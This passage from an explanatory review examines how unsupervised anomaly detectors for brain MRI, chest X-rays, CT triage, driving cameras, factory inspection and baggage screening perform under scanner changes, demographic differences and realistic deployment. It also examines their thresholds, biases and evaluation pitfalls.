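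Frotscher and colleagues suggest that models rely more on scanner-specific cues when lesions are large. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, since a detector with a Dice score of 0.15 can't get much worse. The groups were also so small that a modest decline could have gone undetected. FAE's sensitivity is more informative because FAE, like the three stable methods, uses pretrained features, but it scores them with structural similarity. The researchers suspect that this score, which treats detailed feature maps as if they were images, makes FAE sensitive to the scanner.

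Feature methods therefore held up better when the scanner changed, but even on an unfamiliar scanner, Disyre scored more than twice as high as UniAD, the best feature method.

### False alarms in healthy people

Frotscher and colleagues also applied the fixed thresholds to T1 scans from three groups of healthy people. The first group's scans resembled the training data. The other two groups came from several cities. One was scanned on 3-tesla scanners and the other on 1.5-tesla scanners, which have a weaker magnetic field and were rare in training. The table gives the percentage of healthy voxels that each detector flagged.

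| Method | Similar to training (92 people) | Other 3-tesla scanners (105) | 1.5-tesla scanners (139) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | 8.30 | 10.6 | 12.3 |
| IterMask | 1.71 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| ANDi | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Disyre | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| FAE | 0.22 | 1.23 | 1.44 |
| UniAD | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Reverse distillation | 1.29 | 3.16 | 7.95 |
| PatchCore | 0.03 | 0.47 | 1.84 |

PatchCore had the fewest false positives on familiar scans but nearly 60 times as many on the 1.5-tesla scans. In a brain of 1.4 million 1 mm³ voxels, its false positives would grow from less than 0.5 cm³ to about 26 cm³. Feature methods were stable in outlining strokes, but that stability clearly doesn't extend to false positives. ANDi's false-positive rate was at most about 1.5 times its rate on familiar scans, and Disyre's stayed at or below 0.2%.

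The groups differed in more than their scanners, so the table can't isolate the scanner's effect. But a hospital would face the same mix of differences, and a threshold that works in one hospital could produce far too many alarms in another. Frotscher and colleagues suggest adapting the threshold to the scanner, protocol or patient, but they have not yet tested this.

### Age and sex

In a separate group of 725 healthy adults from a study of ageing, all eight detectors flagged more tissue in older people. The researchers attribute this to normal age-related changes. Some of the flagged tissue may also have been mildly damaged, since people classed as healthy in such studies can still have white matter hyperintensities. Among tumour patients, age had no clear effect on the Dice score of any detector except UniAD, which did worse in older patients.

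All the detectors also flagged more tissue in men than in women, although the training set included both sexes. On T1 scans, FAE wrongly flagged 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women. The gap measured by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, was 0.77 for FAE and 0.13 for Disyre. The researchers conclude that the most accurate detectors were among the least biased.

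Cohen's d can make a large relative gap look small if individuals vary widely. PatchCore's d was only 0.10, but it flagged about 50% more tissue in men than in women (0.17% against 0.11%). RIAD's d was 0.58, although it flagged only 13% more in men. Disyre's relative gap was 37%, but its overall rate was so low that the extra false alarms would cover very little tissue.

The benchmark's training data covered both sexes and several scanners. In *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) instead trained a VAE on 434 scans of healthy white women, all from Siemens scanners. They then varied one factor at a time and tested whether reconstruction error could identify Alzheimer's disease.

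They ran each test two ways. The first compared patients from the new group with healthy women like those in the training data, as studies often do when a dataset contains no healthy people. The second compared the same patients with healthy people from the new group. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Patients | Scans, healthy and Alzheimer's | Against healthy women like those in training | Against healthy people from the same group |
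|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Siemens scanners | 122 and 131 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| White women, Philips scanners | 171 and 73 | 0.503 | 0.547 |
| White women, GE scanners | 70 and 36 | 0.602 | 0.646 |
| White men, Siemens scanners | 480 and 188 | 0.867 | 0.617 |
| Black women, Siemens scanners | 103 and 16 | 0.555 | 0.564 |
| Asian women, Siemens scanners | 18 and 8 | 0.651 | 0.736 |

The AUROC of 0.867 for men in the first comparison is misleading, because men had larger errors than women whether or not they were ill. The model mostly distinguished men from women rather than detecting Alzheimer's disease much better in men. When the researchers compared male patients with healthy men, the AUROC fell to 0.617. Men still had larger errors than women of similar age and brain volume, and the researchers could not explain why.

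Bercea and colleagues emphasise a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is close to average precision. In the second comparison, it fell from 0.648 for the original group to 0.384 for men. But random guessing would on average score the share of patients in the test, and this share also fell, from 52% to 28%. Much of the apparent decline therefore comes from having fewer patients per healthy person. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell by only 0.03.

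The race results are even less certain. The paper reports a 330% drop in the precision–recall measure for Black women, which exceeds 100% because the researchers divided the difference by the lower score. This measure also tends to fall when a disease is less common, and only 13% of that group had Alzheimer's disease, against 52% in the original group. The AUROC fell by 0.08, but with only 16 patients, its standard error is also about 0.08 by the usual approximation. The study is too small to measure racial bias, but it gives reason to test for it. The drop on Philips scanners, from 0.646 to 0.547, was measured in larger groups.

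### The make-up of the training set

Chest X-ray collections are large enough to test how a group's share of the training data affects a detector's performance on that group. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, trained 1,560 models on three public collections. They held the number of training images constant while varying the share of each sex, age group or race from 0% to 100%. Their main detector was FAE, and they repeated the tests with reverse distillation.

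They first had to decide how to measure performance within a group. Suppose healthy men score 1, men with disease score 3, healthy women score 4 and women with disease score 6. Within each sex, the ordinary AUROC is a perfect 1. But a hospital that uses one threshold for everyone can't detect every case of disease without also flagging every healthy woman.

The researchers therefore proposed the subgroup AUROC (sAUROC), the chance that a random diseased patient from the whole population scores higher than a random healthy member of the group. In this example, it is 1 for men and 0.5 for women.

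A high sAUROC mainly means that a group's healthy members get few false alarms. It does not show that the detector finds disease in that group. With a threshold of 5, the example detector would miss every man with disease, even though the sAUROC for men is perfect.

A group's sAUROC rose in nearly a straight line as its share of the training data grew. The researchers could predict the results for mixtures in between from the results at 0% and 100% alone, with an average error of about 0.006 or less. The relation was much weaker for white patients in the tests of race.

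Training on equal numbers of men and women did not equalise performance. On ChestX-ray14, the sAUROC was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Equalising the scores required a training set that was about 70% female on CheXpert and 80% female on MIMIC-CXR. On ChestX-ray14, the scores were closest when the training set contained only women, but they were still not equal. With balanced training, FAE showed no significant difference between Black and white patients.

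When the researchers trained on MIMIC-CXR's natural mix of patients, the disadvantages of being older and being female added up, so older women had the most false alarms. The gap between men and women was 0.042 among people aged 31 or younger and 0.085 among those aged 61 or older. Part of the age gap could come from faulty labels, because the software that extracted the diagnoses from radiology reports is known to make more errors for the oldest patients.

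In these X-rays, healthy women were more likely than healthy men to be flagged as abnormal, whereas the reverse was true in the brain scans. A developer can't assume that sex bias will run in the same direction for another kind of image.

Checking only recorded characteristics such as age and sex can also miss the patients for whom a model works worst. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to look for subgroups in 223,228 chest X-rays. The model tested was a conventional classifier trained to recognise enlarged hearts. Its accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded characteristics, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across the groups the algorithm found. Finer groupings tend to show wider gaps anyway, but the images in many of these groups shared recognisable features, such as how they were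 taken. Nobody appears to have run an equally large search on an anomaly detector.

### More training scans

To test whether the amount of training data mattered, Frotscher and colleagues retrained the detectors on only 92 T1 scans, about 3% of the original number. They left out RIAD because its training was unstable. Average Dice scores on the validation lesions hardly changed, except for UniAD. False alarms on healthy scans were also stable, except for UniAD and IterMask. They conclude that the algorithms limit performance more than the amount of data does.

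This is good evidence that adding more scans of the same kind helps little. It doesn't show that adding scans from other scanners would help as little, because the researchers measured false alarms only on the healthy group that resembled the training data, and the problem was larger on the other two groups. PatchCore could hardly have shown a benefit, since its memory bank held features from only 92 scans in the main test too. Building even that bank took about three days.

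FAE's results did not improve when the researchers gave it a deeper autoencoder and features from a stronger pretrained ImageNet classifier. For all the feature methods and two of the reconstruction methods, getting better at the training task did not reliably improve lesion detection.

### How test design raises scores

Published results are often higher than those in the benchmark. In the March 2026 version of their review, Mahé and colleagues report Dice scores of roughly 0.30 to 0.75 and voxel-level AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.97 across 33 studies from 2018 to 2025. Results were generally better for tumours than for small or diffuse lesions. No model family was consistently best among autoencoders, VAEs, diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (which are trained to generate images that a second network classifies as real). The review also found little testing on data from outside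 the original study.

Behrendt and colleagues reviewed 89 studies and similarly concluded that differences in scans, processing and scoring make it hard to tell which model is best. Some of these differences also make the scores too high.

If all the test patients have the same disease, choosing the threshold that gives the best Dice score on their scans tunes the detector to that disease. A threshold fixed in advance has to be a compromise between large tumours and tiny lesions.

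The benchmark reports scores with both the best threshold and a fixed one. For tumours on T2 scans, Disyre's score barely changed, from 0.646 with the best threshold to 0.645 with the fixed one. For multiple sclerosis on T2 scans, PatchCore's score fell from 0.058 to 0.015 and Disyre's from 0.205 to 0.172. Using the best threshold therefore inflated scores most for some of the lesions that were already hardest to detect.

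Even the results at fixed thresholds are somewhat optimistic, because the validation scans came from the same lesion collections as the test scans. The researchers also used the validation scans to decide when to stop training, which a hospital with only healthy scans could not do. Many detectors performed best well before training had finished. For example, the T1 version of FAE stopped after 20,000 of 40,000 steps.

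Fixing the threshold in advance can also make two equally good detectors look different. Suppose both find 40 cm³ of a 50 cm³ tumour, but the first also marks 10 cm³ of healthy tissue and the second marks 30 cm³. Their Dice scores are 0.80 and 0.67. If raising the second detector's threshold slightly would remove the extra 20 cm³ without losing any of the detected tumour, the gap comes from the threshold, not the anomaly map.

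Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee chose thresholds on 24 patients to allow a set volume of false positives, then measured the actual volume in 312 other patients. A significant difference in Dice score between two methods disappeared when they compared the methods at the same measured volume of false positives.

They also repeated their comparison of four methods with 15,552 reasonable combinations of evaluation choices. The choice of method accounted for at least 95% of the variation in voxel-level AUROC and 77% of the variation in Dice score, but only 14% of the variation in the share of lesions found. That share depended mostly on what counted as a separate lesion and how much of it a detector had to mark, so a claim that one method finds more lesions than another means little without those definitions.

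Simple mistakes can matter just as much. In one case, the stored anomaly maps listed their axes in a different order from the reference outlines. This lowered a diffusion model's voxel-level AUROC from 0.873 to 0.583 but hardly affected its slice-level AUROC, presumably because each slice still contained about the same total error. Someone checking only the slice-level scores would probably have missed the mistake.

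Scans of healthy people made on the same machines as the patients' scans are scarce, so some researchers train on lesion-free slices from the patients instead. The brain dataset in *BMAD* (2023), a collection of medical benchmarks, takes all its images from 1,251 tumour cases. Its training set is 7,500 slices in which no tumour is outlined.

This avoids a change of scanner between normal and abnormal images, but the model may learn to treat tissue displaced by a nearby tumour as normal. Taking the healthy scans from another source brings back the scanner difference, as the 0.867 for men with Alzheimer's disease illustrates. The cleanest solution is to scan healthy people and patients on the same machines, but few public collections were made this way.

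**Easy datasets and weak baselines.** Cai and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder on Hyper-Kvasir, an endoscopy dataset. Its AUROC of 0.995 was higher than those of four of the five published methods in their comparison and 0.001 below that of the fifth.

On the OCT2017 retinal scans, a more elaborate method, AE-FLOW, had scored 0.982. The earlier paper reported 0.830 for a plain autoencoder, which put AE-FLOW 0.15 ahead. Cai and colleagues obtained 0.964 with a plain autoencoder, which reduces the lead to 0.02. They conclude that neither dataset is hard enough to compare methods.

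A high score on an image can also come from the wrong part of it. Bercea and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which polyp detectors still did extremely well after researchers removed the polyps from the error maps. *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images* (2024) describes a related problem on FLAIR scans, where methods with blurry reconstructions sometimes located lesions better than those with sharp ones. The review recommends testing simple baselines alongside newer models and checking reconstruction quality as well as the detection score.

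### Rare conditions

Almost all these tests used a few common diseases. *NOVA* (Bercea, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this undermines the purpose of anomaly detection. Even if a model never trains on lesions, its developers can keep adjusting it until it finds the tumours or strokes in the usual test sets. Those adjustments may not make it any better at finding a disease nobody expected.

One benchmark contains 906 brain MRI scans from Eurorad, an archive of teaching cases. The scans cover 281 rare conditions, including congenital, metabolic and inflammatory ones. Two radiology residents independently drew boxes around the abnormalities in each scan, and a senior neuroradiologist settled the 247 cases in which they still disagreed. The benchmark has no training set because its creators intend it only for testing.

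This test used general models that process both images and text, not autoencoders. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the area covered by the two together. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best, finding 406 of the 1,068 abnormalities with 672 false boxes. Gemini 2.0 Flash found 227, with 899 false boxes. These models are now old, and their training data may have included some Eurorad cases, which would have made the test easier.

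In *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 55% of the abnormalities in a dataset that included common conditions such as tumours and strokes, but 37% of those in NOVA, which covers rare conditions. The image sources also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *GAZE* (2026) notes that the NOVA evaluation code is not public, which makes it hard to compare scores between papers.

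NOVA can't yet be used to measure how well reconstruction methods detect rare disease. Its images are single slices in three orientations and several MRI types, with the skull still visible and the brightness not standardised. A detector trained on horizontal T2 slices with the skull removed would give many of these images a high error even if the brain were healthy. A fair test would need healthy slices with the same variety, so that researchers could measure how much of the error came from the disease.

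## Use in hospitals, factories and vehicles

A hospital that installs an anomaly detector has to act on individual alarms. How often those alarms are right depends on both the detector and how common the disease is.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients, 1% of whom have the disease. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the 100 patients with the disease. If it also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy patients, it raises 990 false alarms, and only one alert in 12 is correct.

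Suppose a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. False alarms rise to 2,970, and one alert in 34 is correct. Staff must review 3,060 scans instead of 1,080 to find the same 90 patients, and they still miss ten.

Raising the threshold can bring the false-alarm rate back to 10%, but whether this lowers sensitivity depends on how the new scanner changes the scores of diseased scans. If the scanner adds the same amount to every score, raising the threshold by that amount restores both the false-alarm rate and sensitivity. If it raises healthy scores but also shows lesions with less contrast, so that diseased scores stay the same, the higher threshold cuts sensitivity from 90% to 70%, assuming that healthy and diseased scores follow bell curves of equal width.

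### Recalibrating at a new site

A hospital can reset the false-alarm rate using only healthy local scans, but it needs a fair number of them. With 100 scans, a threshold meant to flag 10% of healthy patients will typically flag between 4% and 16%. With 1,000 scans, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. If disease is rare, the hospital can use unlabelled recent scans instead, because a few diseased ones barely change the threshold.

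To check sensitivity as well, the hospital needs local scans with confirmed disease, which this kind of detector was supposed to make unnecessary. It also has to repeat these checks after each change of scanner or protocol. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, suggests that hospitals record what their images look like when they accept an AI tool, then re-evaluate the tool if the images change.

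### Sorting emergency brain scans

The most detailed clinical test concerns the order in which radiologists read brain CT scans. In *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2022) trained a generative adversarial network on 34,085 normal scans from a hospital in Seoul. Like a standard autoencoder, the network redraws each slice as a normal one and scores the difference from the original.

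The algorithm counts only the error inside a mask of suspicious pixels. For each slice, it subtracts the average error for normal slices at the same position in the head and divides by the standard deviation of those errors. This prevents slices that are always hard to reconstruct from dominating the patient's score, which is the sum over up to 32 slices.

Lee and colleagues chose thresholds on a separate tuning set from the Seoul hospital, then applied them unchanged to 273 other patients there and 1,795 at a second hospital. The test was more realistic than most because it used consecutive emergency patients.

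| Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity, first hospital | False alarms, first hospital | Sensitivity, second hospital | False alarms, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best balance on the tuning set | 71% | 22% | 78% | 19% |
| 95% sensitivity on the tuning set | 90% | 40% | 89% | 37% |
| 100% sensitivity on the tuning set | 100% | 58% | 96% | 53% |

The thresholds carried over well from one hospital to the other. CT may be an easier case than MRI, because CT brightness follows a physical scale calibrated against water and air, whereas MRI brightness has no fixed units. The two hospitals are also affiliated with the same medical school, so their practices may be more alike than those of two hospitals chosen at random. The tuning set contained labelled emergencies, so choosing the thresholds required known anomalies.

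At the second hospital, 197 patients (11%) had an emergency. With the balanced threshold, the detector found 153 of them and missed 44, while raising 305 false alarms. One alert in three was right. If only 1% of patients had an emergency and the error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 25 would be right.

The algorithm's performance varied by disease. At the second hospital, the AUROC was 0.94 for hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid) and 0.92 for masses, but 0.86 for bleeding, which accounted for 65% of the emergencies. This may be because the algorithm smooths its error map with a median filter 17 pixels wide, which could erase a thin layer of blood.

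Lee and colleagues then simulated the effect on waiting times. Two radiologists read the 1,795 scans in blocks of about 23, once with flagged scans moved to the front and once without, at least two weeks apart. The median wait for an emergency scan fell from 422.5 seconds to 70.5. For the 44 emergencies that the detector missed, the wait typically grew by 71 seconds, because the flagged scans were read first.

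The benefit may be somewhat overstated, because the emergency scans seem to have started unusually far back in the queue. Without triage, they waited a median of 422.5 seconds and the others 327, whereas the two groups should have waited about equally long if the order within each block had been random. The simulation also used old scans and readers who had no other work. In a real department the queue would be longer, which could increase both the time saved on detected emergencies and the delay to missed ones.

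### Checking scans before radiotherapy planning

Some clinics plan prostate radiotherapy from MRI alone, using software that converts each scan into a synthetic CT. The gate of Kadhim and colleagues is meant to catch scans that are unsuitable for this software before they are converted. For example, the manufacturer does not intend the software for patients with hip implants. Kadhim and colleagues describe one patient whose metal hip implant obscured part of the MRI. Clinically approved software converted the scan into a CT with missing bone and false soft tissue.

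At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the gate detected 91.0% of simulated artefacts and 90.9% of real anomalies. These figures need some caution because the researchers read them off the test results instead of fixing a threshold beforehand, and with about 50 normal scans, a 5% rate corresponds to two or three scans. The 90.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the five missed hydrogel spacers, which would by themselves limit sensitivity to 86% of the 36 anomalies. The two results probably come from different thresholds or sets of cases.

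The study was retrospective and did not test whether flagged scans led to planning errors or whether scans that passed were safe to plan from. A gate could have a high AUROC for unusual scans and still flag mostly scans that the planning software handles well.

### Bipolar disorder at seven sites

*A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* (Sampaio, Tassi and colleagues, 2025) tested an autoencoder on bipolar disorder, a much subtler condition. Its input was 170 measurements per person, such as the thickness of the cortex in one region, rather than an image. The researchers trained it on 1,109 healthy young adults from one American study and applied it to 363 healthy people and 187 people with bipolar disorder, whose scans came from seven other sites.

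They first corrected for differences between sites. For each measurement, they used the healthy volunteers at each site to estimate how far that site's values were shifted and stretched relative to the training study, allowing for age and sex, and then undid both for everyone at the site. If one scanner made healthy cortex look 0.1 mm too thick, for example, the correction would subtract 0.1 mm from patients and volunteers alike. The correction reduced a classifier's F1 score for recognising the site from 95% to 23%.

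Patients had a slightly higher median reconstruction error than healthy people (0.226 versus 0.199), and the AUROC was 0.61. Accuracy was 58% at the threshold that best separated the groups. Labeling everyone healthy would have missed every patient but been correct for 66% of the people tested.

Even this small difference may be partly an artefact, because the correction was fitted to the same healthy people in the test, which would tend to make their measurements look more normal than the patients'. After the correction, healthy people's measurements no longer differed detectably between sites, but some differences between sites remained among patients.

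Sampaio and colleagues don't present the model as a diagnostic test. On average, about three of a patient's 170 measurements were abnormal, compared with two for a healthy person, and patients had less in common with one another than with the healthy group. The researchers interpret this as evidence that bipolar disorder has no single pattern in the brain's structure. To use the correction, a hospital needs scans of healthy volunteers from its own machines, which few hospitals have.

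All three studies used existing scans. Lee and colleagues called for prospective trials in 2022, and Kadhim and colleagues were still calling for them in October 2026. No one appears to have published a prospective trial of a reconstruction-based detector in routine care.

### Monitoring the inputs of another AI system

Autoencoders can also help monitor other medical AI systems by checking whether the images those systems receive have changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes drift, a change in the distribution of many inputs, from an anomaly, a single input far from the training data. Drift usually reduces performance gradually, while one anomalous image can cause a sudden error.

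Detecting a small shift across many scans requires different statistics from detecting one abnormal scan. Suppose healthy scans have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a software update raises every score by 0.2. The change is too small to make any individual scan look unusual, but it is obvious in the average of 4,000 scans, which has a standard error of only 0.03. One patient with a very high score of 30 moves that average by just 0.005, so a drift monitor would never find that patient.

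Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift monitoring on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. They used the autoencoder's code instead of its reconstruction error:

1. A pretrained autoencoder turns each X-ray into a code of 512 values.
2. A statistic called maximum mean discrepancy compares a set of earlier codes with a set of recent ones. It is large when codes resemble others from their own set more than they resemble codes from the other set.
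3. The method shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates the statistic. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it reports drift.

One version combined the autoencoder's latent code with the outputs of the disease classifier being monitored. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, with some delay, while the classifier's AUROC hardly changed. That AUROC was averaged over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19, so it could not show how the classifier handled the new disease.

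Detecting smaller changes required many images. When the researchers replaced part of the recent set with X-rays of men, the test reached significance only when each set had 4,000 images and the replacements made up at least 40% of the recent set. It never reached significance with 500 images per set. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

The monitor also seemed much more sensitive to some age groups than to others. It detected a change when 5% of the images were replaced with those of people aged 18 to 35, but for people aged 65 or over it took 30%. Kore and colleagues see this as a possible inequity and couldn't explain it. Part of the gap comes from how they measured the change. Young adults made up only 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement raised their share to nearly 11%. Older people already made up 62%, so the 30% replacement raised their share to about 73%.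 The two shares therefore rose by about 5 and 11 percentage points, a smaller difference than that between 5% and 30%.

Repeated testing creates false alarms. A hospital that ran such a test every week at the usual 5% significance level would expect two or three false alarms a year even without drift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends the cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations from the expected value and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If the daily average should be 10 and the method ignores deviations of up to 0.5, a lasting rise to 11 adds 0.5 a day to the total, which reaches a limit of 4 after eight days.

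Newer monitoring systems often replace the autoencoder with a pretrained network. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) says that VAEs pose several challenges when used to summarise images for monitoring. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues used features from a network pretrained on radiology images in a trial at two British hospital trusts. They ran old chest X-rays through two commercial AI tools to imitate daily use.

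The monitor flagged a small share of the X-rays as outliers, mostly because of image-quality problems that staff could fix. But the researchers set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of the scores, so the monitor would have flagged a little under 10% of almost any collection. They could report input monitoring for only one of the two trusts because the platform had deleted the other's raw data after 30 days.

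### Cameras on self-driving cars

In driving, the alarm is meant to warn that the steering network may fail. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, which trains an autoencoder on camera images from normal driving in a simulator. It averages the reconstruction error over recent frames, so that one odd frame doesn't stop the car.

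SelfOracle sets its threshold without any examples of failure. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The user then picks a false-alarm rate and reads the threshold off the curve. In one case, the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392 = 0.038. The threshold would be 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.065 for a 1% rate.

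The test drives added darkness, rain, snow and fog. With a VAE and a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 crashes and departures from the road, or 77%. Its false-alarm rate was 4.6% in familiar conditions but 11.9% in the changed ones, where only 28% of alarms came before a failure. As with a new scanner, the change in conditions raised the false-alarm rate. But heavy rain is an unfamiliar condition, so a driver might welcome some of the alarms counted as false.

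The same experiment shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee that a threshold fixed in advance will work well. A recurrent network that predicted each frame from earlier ones ranked the images almost as well as the VAE, with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with 0.924. But its threshold at the 5% setting was far too high, so it predicted only 50 of 513 failures.

The warnings were also nearly as good six seconds before a failure as they were closer to it. Stocco and colleagues attribute this to the test tracks, where the weather worsened gradually. SelfOracle may therefore have been detecting bad weather rather than an approaching crash.

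*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with ensembles in the same simulator. An ensemble is a set of steering networks trained from different random starting points, and it raises an alarm when their steering angles disagree. The table gives the percentage of failures predicted and, in brackets, the percentage of alarms that were correct, averaged over warnings one to three seconds ahead.

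| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95 (72) | 100 (42) | 100 (100) |
| Moderate weather | 84 (44) | 89 (91) | 90 (91) |
| Faulty steering network, sunny weather | 57 (65) | 92 (100) | 93 (98) |

SelfOracle did worst at predicting failures caused by the steering network in normal weather. This is expected because its autoencoder processes only the camera image and has no access to the steering network. It predicted 82% of these failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead, presumably because the camera view becomes unusual only once the car starts to leave its lane.

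The ensembles performed better than SelfOracle overall, although the small one raised more false alarms in extreme weather. The small ensemble needed 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 17.7 for the ensemble of 50. Grewal and colleagues used the test results to pick the best threshold setting for each method, so all the detection figures are somewhat optimistic.

Pretrained features have become more common in driving too. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found them clearly better at detecting unfamiliar content and changed conditions in whole scenes.

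### Factory inspection

A factory has several advantages over a hospital. It can keep the camera, lighting and position of each part constant, and it can photograph as many good parts as it needs. If the lighting changes, engineers can recalibrate the same day, and they can usually reinspect a flagged part at little cost. The images in MVTec AD, a popular benchmark, were taken under similarly controlled conditions, and the best methods now score close to the maximum on them.

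*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) kept the MVTec AD objects and defects but replaced the controlled backgrounds with random textures. Popular detectors' performance fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and their ranking sometimes changed. To address this, the paper's method finds the object first and looks for defects only within it.

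The engine-blade photographs used to test NFAD come from AeBAD, a dataset in which the imaging conditions deliberately differ between training and testing. NFAD had the highest AUROC reported on AeBAD at the time. Cao and colleagues warn that most industrial benchmarks show little about how a detector will behave when the imaging setup changes.

MVTec AD 2, a newer collection, contains photographs of eight kinds of object, each taken under at least four lighting conditions. Its measure of how well a detector locates defects, AU-PRO, reflects how much of each defect the anomaly map covers while false positives stay below a limit, here 5%. According to *SuperAD* (2025), the AU-PRO of one detector, MSFlow, was 51.1% lower under mixed lighting than on the standard test set.

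A change in imaging conditions can affect a detector's ability to identify defective parts more or less than its ability to locate the defects. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested a detector that rebuilds an image's features from a few normal prototypes taken from the image itself. Under one change in lighting, the version with six prototypes lost 1.7 points of AUROC, which measures detection, and 9.3 points of AU-PRO, which measures localization. The version with one prototype lost 5.1 and 4.3 points, respectively. Overexposure slightly raised the AUROC of both versions. Each comparison used only 4 to 12 normal images per object and lighting condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

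A factory might need a new threshold even if AUROC fell only slightly in such a test, because the normal and defective images in each comparison came from the same lighting condition. If a brighter lamp doubled every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold might reject every good part.

### Baggage screening

X-ray security screening lacks most of the factory's advantages. The machine is fixed, but bags vary, and the harmless objects in them keep overlapping in new combinations. In 2018 Akcay and colleagues tested GANomaly, an autoencoder with adversarial training, on X-ray images of baggage. Its AUROC was about 0.75 for guns, but for knives, which have simple shapes, it was only about 0.52, barely better than guessing.

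Weapons are also far rarer than most diseases. If one bag in 100,000 contained a weapon, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would stop about 1,000 harmless bags for every one that held a weapon. Opening a bag is quicker than following up a suspicious scan, so an airport might accept more false alarms per weapon than a hospital would per case of disease.
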